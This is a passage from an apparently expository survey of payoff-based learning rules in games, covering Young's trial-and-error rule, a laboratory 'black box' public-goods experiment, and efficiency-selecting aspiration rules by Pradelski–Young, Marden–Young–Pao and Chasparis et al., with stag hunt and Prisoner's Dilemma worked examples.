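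Young's rule also relies on players recognising when a payoff is exactly the same as before. Suppose a content player's payoff varies slightly and is equally likely to fall above or below the player's benchmark. Two low payoffs in a row make the player discontent, which happens within six periods on average, however small the variation. The benchmark can only rise in the meantime, which makes low payoffs more likely.

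As a partial remedy, Young lets players ignore payoff changes up to some tolerance. They then spend most of their time at approximate equilibria, where no player can gain more than the tolerance by deviating, provided that every group can change someone else's payoff by more than the tolerance. In the stag hunt, the tolerance must be below 1, because a player who chooses B gets 4 or 3 depending on the other player's choice. If payoffs vary more than this, a player has to average many of them before judging an action, as in regret testing.

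The theorem gives no guarantee for games without a pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two content players stay at one pure profile until the loser tries the other side of the coin, which takes 1/ε periods on average. The winner then starts losing, becomes discontent and searches, and soon both are content at some pure profile again. By symmetry, the players spend a quarter of their time at each profile in the long run, as in the mixed equilibrium. But at ε = 0.01, one player typically loses about a hundred times in a row, although it could win by turning over its coin. Young considered extending the rule to mixed equilibria by having players compare average payoffs over large samples, but expected the result to be more complex and less intuitive.

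### How people search when they see only their own payoffs

Young did not intend the rule to describe human behaviour, though he thought some of its elements might be realistic. In *Learning in a black box* (Nax, Burton-Chellew et al., 2016), he and his co-authors tested several of them in the laboratory.

In each period, participants received 40 coins and could contribute any number of them to a group of four. The computer multiplied the group's contributions by a rate of return *e* and divided the result equally, so a participant received

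(*e*/4) · (total contributions) + (40 − own contribution)

With *e* = 1.6, each contributed coin returned 0.4 coins to the contributor, so giving nothing was the dominant action. With *e* = 6.4, it returned 1.6 coins, so giving everything was dominant.

The 236 participants each made 80 decisions, in four phases of 20 periods, and the computer formed new groups every period. In two of the phases, participants did not know they were in groups. The instructions mentioned no other players and described a "black box" that used a mathematical function with a random component to determine how many coins participants got back for the coins they put in. Participants saw only their own contributions and payoffs. In the other two phases, they knew the rules of the game and saw what the others in their group had done.

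For their main analysis, Nax and colleagues used the 4,960 observations from the eight sessions that began with the black box. They compared behaviour after a fall in payoff with behaviour after a steady or rising payoff.

| Behaviour | After a fall | After a steady or rising payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last contribution | 23% | 33% |
| Average size of a change | 11.4 coins | 9.2 coins |
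| Standard deviation of changes | 15.6 coins | 13.6 coins |
| Returns to the earlier contribution after trying another | 21% | 8% |
| Average next change after raising the contribution | −6.5 coins | −1.6 coins |
| Average next change after lowering the contribution | +5.5 coins | +2.5 coins |

All these differences were statistically significant. The first and fourth rows match most directly with Young's rule, in which players search more after a disappointment and abandon experiments that fail. The size and spread of the changes are more closely related to models of foraging bees, which fly far away when a patch of flowers stops yielding nectar. The last two rows test whether people continue in a direction that has paid off. On average they turned back even after a success, though by less than after a failure.

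In another comparison, Nax and colleagues isolated passive errors by looking at participants who had kept the same contribution for two periods while their payoff changed because of the other players. These participants were 13 percentage points more likely to change their contribution next after a fall in payoff than after a rise. This response distinguishes interactive trial and error from simple experimentation, in which a fall in the payoff from a player's benchmark action never causes the player to search.

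The participants nevertheless searched far more than content players do under Young's rule. Even when their payoff had held steady or risen, they changed their contribution about two thirds of the time. They returned to their earlier contribution after only a fifth of failed attempts, whereas a content player always does. The design may explain some of this searching. The groups changed every period, so the same contribution rarely gave the same payoff twice. The experiment also lasted only 20 periods, which leaves little time for rare experiments.

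The experiment also did not require the kind of search that Young's rule makes possible, because every participant had a dominant action and could find it without waiting for others to move. Even so, with the low rate of return, contributions fell only gradually from nearly random levels towards zero. With the high rate, only some participants learned to contribute everything.

Most of these patterns also appeared when participants knew the rules and saw the others' contributions. People may therefore search this way even when they could work out the best action, so we cannot infer from the patterns that a lack of information causes them.

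## Aspiration rules that select efficient outcomes

Young's mood-based rule leads players to pure equilibria, but not reliably to the better ones. In the stag hunt, leaving either equilibrium takes two experiments, and discontent players settle for a payoff of 4 about as readily as a payoff of 5. Players can do better if they are more selective about which payoffs they accept.

### Accepting gains and settling on high payoffs

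Pradelski and Young (2010), in *Learning Efficient Nash Equilibria in Distributed Systems*, keep the four moods and change two probabilities. Under Young's original rule, a content player always adopts an experiment that pays more, and a discontent player settles with a probability that does not depend on the experimentation rate ε. Under the new rule:

- A content player whose experiment pays Δ more than its benchmark adopts the new action with probability ε^*G*(Δ).
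- A discontent player who receives *u* settles on its current action with probability ε^*F*(*u*).

The exponents are decreasing linear functions:

*G*(Δ) = *g*₂ − *g*₁Δ and *F*(*u*) = *f*₂ − *f*₁*u*, with *g*₁ and *f*₁ above zero

Because ε is below 1, a smaller exponent means a higher probability, so players are more likely to accept large gains and high payoffs. Pradelski and Young make a discontent player's acceptance probability depend on the payoff level because a player who has tried many actions in a row no longer has much reason to compare the latest payoff with an old benchmark.

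With *n* players, the exponents must satisfy

0 < *G*(Δ) < 1/2 and 0 < *F*(*u*) < 1/(2*n*)

for every gain and payoff that can occur in the game. In terms of resistance, adopting an improvement then costs less than half as much as an experiment. The same is true of all *n* players settling at once.

Pradelski and Young prove that in every interdependent game with a pure Nash equilibrium, the stochastically stable states are the pure equilibria with the highest total payoff. Any other pure equilibrium that is better for one player is therefore worse for another. The journal version, Pradelski and Young (2012), appears to have no correction.

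### Why the stag hunters now choose (A,A)

Suppose the stag hunters use *F*(*u*) = 0.24 − 0.04*u* and *G*(Δ) = 0.4 − 0.1Δ, which meet the bounds. A discontent player accepts a payoff of 5 with probability ε^0.04 and a payoff of 4 with probability ε^0.08.

Leaving either equilibrium still takes two experiments, after which both players can become discontent. At a mismatched profile, one accepted experiment is enough. The switch from A to B, which gains 3, has the lowest resistance, 1 + *G*(3) = 1.1.

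Once both are discontent, the resistance of settling on a profile is the sum of *F* over the two payoffs.

| Profile | Leaving | Settling | Settling minus leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A,A) | 2 | 0.08 | −1.92 |
| (B,B) | 2 | 0.16 | −1.84 |
| (A,B) or (B,A) | 1.1 | 0.32 | −0.78 |

The proof shows that the total resistance of a profile's best tree equals the profile's entry in the last column plus the same constant for every profile. (A,A) has the lowest entry, so it is the long-run outcome. The two equilibria are equally hard to leave, but players who are searching accept (A,A) more readily. Risk dominance does not affect the result, because leaving either equilibrium takes two experiments no matter how much a lone deviator loses.

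### Welfare against stability

When a game has no pure equilibrium, the same comparison gives a formula for where play spends its time. Let *W* be the total payoff at a profile and *S* the most that any one player could gain there by switching alone. Settling has a resistance of *nf*₂ − *f*₁*W*, and leaving has a resistance of 1 + *g*₂ − *g*₁*S*. The stochastically stable profiles are therefore those that maximise

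*f*₁*W* − *g*₁*S*

Players settle on a profile more easily when its total payoff is high, and they leave it more easily when the temptation to deviate is large. Pradelski and Young illustrate this with the following game.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **B** | 24, 23 | 10, 20 |

Total payoffs are 60 at (A,A), 47 at (B,A) and 30 at (B,B), and the largest gains from deviating are 10, 6 and 3, respectively. The players mostly play (A,A) if *g*₁/*f*₁ is below 3.25, (B,A) if it is between 3.25 and about 5.67, and (B,B) if it is higher. No ratio leads them to play (A,B) most of the time, because it is as unstable as (A,A) and has a lower total payoff. The choice of acceptance functions therefore determines how much welfare the players give up for stability.

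### Maximising total payoff, in or out of equilibrium

Equilibrium is sometimes the wrong target. A wind turbine that extracts as much power as it can slows the wind for the turbines behind it, so a wind farm at equilibrium may produce less than it could. Engineers understand these interactions too poorly to adjust each turbine's payoff to account for them. *Achieving Pareto Optimality Through Distributed Learning* (Marden, Young and Pao, 2011; later published as Marden, Pao and Young, 2014) presents a rule designed for this problem. The rule has only two moods and requires payoffs of at least 0 and below 1.

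1. A content player takes its benchmark action with probability 1 − ε^*c*, where *c* is a constant greater than the number of players. Otherwise it tries another action at random. A discontent player always picks at random.
2. A content player that took its benchmark action and received its benchmark payoff stays content.
3. In every other case, the player becomes content with probability ε^(1 − *u*), where *u* is the payoff it has just received, and takes its latest action and payoff as its benchmarks. Otherwise it becomes discontent.

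Any surprise can make a player discontent, even a rise in its payoff or a successful experiment of its own. One experiment is therefore enough to make every player discontent, whether or not the players are at an equilibrium. Leaving any profile has a resistance of *c*, so profiles differ only in the resistance of settling on them, which is the sum of 1 − *u* over all *n* players, or *n* − *W*.

Marden and colleagues prove that in interdependent games, the stochastically stable profiles are exactly those with the highest total payoff. They use an example to show why the theorem requires interdependence. The row player gets 1/2 from A and 1/4 from B whatever the column player does. The column player gets 1/4 at (A,A), 3/4 at (B,B) and 0 when the actions differ. Total payoff is highest at (B,B), but (A,A) is stochastically stable because the column player cannot change the row player's payoff.

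### The two aims in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Marden and colleagues work through a Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 2/3 |
| **Defect** | 2/3, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The next table compares their rule, with *c* set to 2 as in their calculation, to Pradelski and Young's rule with *F*(*u*) = 0.2 − 0.15*u* and *G*(Δ) = 0.4 − 0.3Δ.

| Profile | Pradelski and Young: leaving | Settling | Difference | Marden and colleagues: leaving | Settling | Difference |
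|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1.35 | 0.25 | −1.10 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| One defects | 1.30 | 0.30 | −1.00 | 2 | 4/3 | −2/3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 0.30 | −1.70 | 2 | 4/3 | −2/3 |

Under Pradelski and Young's rule, a cooperator who tries defecting gains 1/6 and adopts the new action with probability ε^0.35. One accepted experiment is enough to end mutual cooperation, whereas leaving mutual defection takes two experiments, which is far less likely when ε is small. Because of the bounds on *F* and *G*, a higher total payoff can never outweigh this difference, so the players mostly defect.

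Under the learning rule of Marden and colleagues, a player who gains by defecting usually becomes discontent along with the other player. Both then search, and they settle most readily where payoffs are high, so they mostly cooperate. Because the players never observe each other's actions, this cooperation is not sustained by punishment, as it is in an equilibrium of the repeated game.

The two aims can also diverge when a game has several equilibria. For example, *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (2026) tests its methods on a randomly drawn game with three pure equilibria, none of which has the game's highest total payoff.

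### Aspirations that rise and fall together

Chasparis, Arapostathis and Shamma (2011), in *Aspiration Learning in Coordination Games*, extend Karandikar and colleagues' model to any number of players and actions. As in that model, a player repeats an action that meets its aspiration level, and the level moves a fraction of the way (the step size) towards each new payoff, with occasional random shocks. If a payoff *u* falls short of the aspiration level α, the player keeps its action with probability 1 − *k*(α − *u*), or with a small minimum probability *h* if that is higher. Otherwise it switches to another action at random.

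With *k* = 0.2, a stag hunter who aspires to 3 and receives 1 keeps its action with probability 0.6.

The main theorem covers a broad class of coordination games. A game belongs to it if there is a set of desirable profiles with three properties:

- Every player gets at least as much at a desirable profile as at any other.
- At any other profile that is not a Nash equilibrium, some player can improve its own payoff without hurting anyone.
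- At any Nash equilibrium outside the set, players can switch actions one after another so that, at each step, those who have switched and the next in line all get less than at the equilibrium.

The last property lets dissatisfaction spread between players. In the stag hunt, with (A,A) as the only desirable profile, a player who tries A at (B,B) gets 1 instead of 4 and lowers the other player's payoff to 3. Both are then dissatisfied and may reach (A,A). Because a lone defector earns more than under mutual cooperation, the Prisoner's Dilemma fits only in the trivial sense that every profile counts as desirable.

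The theorem also requires desirable profiles to be strictly better for everyone than the rest, and shocks to be small. One of two further conditions must hold. Either each desirable profile gives every player their highest payoff in the game, or the players' payoffs at any one profile differ by less than anyone would lose by leaving the desirable set. As shocks become rare and then the step size shrinks, the share of time spent outside the desirable set goes to zero. The stag hunt meets the first condition, and the bound in the proof allows shocks of up to 1/16.

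Here the rule selects (A,A) because it is harder to leave. A shock may make one player dissatisfied with a payoff of 5, and when that player tries other actions, the other becomes dissatisfied too. Their aspirations start to fall but stay between 4 and 5 for a long time, and in that range only (A,A) satisfies both players. With a step size of 0.001, the proof guarantees at least 62 periods in which the players can return to (A,A) before they would accept a lower payoff. Halving the step size doubles this time.

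Chasparis and colleagues also correct a proof in the earlier two-player theory. They point out that Karandikar and colleagues wrongly assumed that the random process has a strong continuity property, and they give an argument that does not need this assumption.

### Networks and fair shares

Chasparis and colleagues also simulated the six-node network game that Chasparis later used for perturbed learning automata, but with a cost of 0.125 per link instead of 0.5. Play again approached the one-way circle, where each node has one link and earns 4.875, and the players' aspirations also approached 4.875. Two-way chains of links are also equilibria, but they need more links. The theorem does not cover this game, because some players can do equally well outside the circle.

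The simulation also used less extreme settings than the theorem assumes. With a shock probability of 0.001 per player, some player received a shock about every 167 periods. An aspiration level with a step size of 0.001 needs about 1,000 periods to recover most of the way from a shock.

In a common-pool game, such as several radios sharing a channel, each player chooses a power level. Only the player with the strictly highest level succeeds, so nobody succeeds if there is a tie at the top. All players are better off when someone succeeds than when nobody does, but each would rather be the one who succeeds. Chasparis and colleagues prove that if the payoff gap between winner and loser is small enough, failures vanish in the limit and each of *n* players succeeds 1/*n* of the time.

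They simulated two players with four power levels that cost 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The winner received 1 and the loser 0.8, minus their costs. Each player's share of successes approached one half. At any one profile, the players' payoffs differed by at most 0.1, while a failure reduced each player's payoff by at least 0.6. If the loser received only 0.4, the maximum difference would be 0.5 and the minimum loss from failure 0.2, and the theorem would no longer apply.

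The equal split follows from symmetry, since any rule that treats all players alike and whose long-run behavior does not depend on its starting point would produce it in a symmetric game. Avoiding failures is harder. The split is equal only in long-run frequencies, so one player may succeed for hundreds of periods before a shock gives the other a turn.

### Whose payoffs count

Adding up payoffs means comparing them across people, which economists usually avoid. Suppose one equilibrium pays two players 3 and 2, and another pays them 2 and 4. Pradelski and Young's rule selects the second because its total is 6 rather than 5. If we measure the first player's payoffs in units a third as large, the totals become 11 and 10, and the rule selects the first, although neither player's preferences have changed. Pradelski and Young acknowledge that their rule implicitly compares payoffs across players,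 because a player's payoffs determine how readily it accepts an outcome.

A weaker conclusion holds when players have different acceptance functions, which need not be linear, as long as the functions are decreasing and meet the bounds. The selected equilibrium is still efficient among the pure equilibria, but the functions determine which efficient equilibrium it is.

For engineers this can be an advantage. A wind farm's operator wants the most power in total, measures every turbine in the same units and can program them all. When players have their own interests, one of them could profit by reacting to its payoffs differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, suppose the row player follows the rule of Marden and colleagues but treats its payoffs of 0, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3 as 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.99. The total is then highest when the row player defects and the column player cooperates, at 0.99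 compared with 0.8 for mutual cooperation. By the theorem, the row player then earns 2/3 most of the time, while the column player earns nothing. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) uses this kind of welfare-maximising rule as its test case for learning with a deviant player.

Even when every player follows the rule, one may do worse than it could guarantee by itself. If mutual cooperation gave each player 0.4, mutual defection gave each 0.2, and a lone defector got 0.9 while its partner got nothing, the total would be highest when one player exploited the other. The exploited player could guarantee itself 0.2 by defecting.

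Setting *F*, *G* or *c* also requires knowing in advance the range of payoffs and an upper bound on the number of players. *Distributed Power Allocation with SINR Constraints Using Trial and Error Learning* (2012) applies such a rule to *K* radio transmitters. It uses *F*(*u*) = (0.2/*K*) · (1 − *u*), which stays within the bounds on *F* if payoffs are at least 0 and below 1.

### How rare experiments must be

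The theorems describe what happens as ε goes to zero, but the preference for efficient outcomes can emerge very slowly as ε falls. In the stag hunt with the acceptance functions above, the time spent at (B,B) relative to (A,A) eventually shrinks in proportion to ε^0.08, so cutting this ratio by a factor of 100 requires dividing ε by 10²⁵. The steepest linear *F* that meets the bounds would reduce that factor to about 10¹⁶. A function that dropped sharply between payoffs of 4 and 5 could reduce it to about 10⁴, but choosing such a function requires knowing the equilibrium payoffs. The time needed to leave an equilibrium also grows with 1/ε².

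Marden and colleagues' rule separates outcomes more sharply. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, the players spend roughly ε^(1/3) as much time at each other profile as at mutual cooperation, because the total payoff from mutual cooperation is higher by 1/3. Both cooperate about 77 percent of the time at ε = 0.001 and 97 percent at ε = 10⁻⁶. But even with *c* just above 2, they stay at a profile for about 500,000 periods at the larger ε and 500 billion at the smaller. With ten players, *c* must exceed 10, so at ε = 0.1 each player experiments less than once in 10 billion periods.

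Pradelski and Young concede that their rule can be very slow. They cite Babichenko's result that uncoupled learning can take exponentially long to reach an outcome that is Pareto-efficient and individually rational, much as Hart and Mansour found for equilibria. They suggest that moderate experimentation might lead quickly to approximate equilibria in some games, but leave the question open.

Stronger assumptions allow finite-time guarantees. *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (2024) bounds how long log-linear learning, in which players revise their actions with logit probabilities, takes to reach an approximately efficient equilibrium of a potential game. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025) studies players who signal whether they are content, and bounds their cumulative regret, the total payoff they lose compared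 with the best profile that gives every player more than a set minimum. Each signal is only one bit, but players who use these signals no longer learn from their own payoffs alone.
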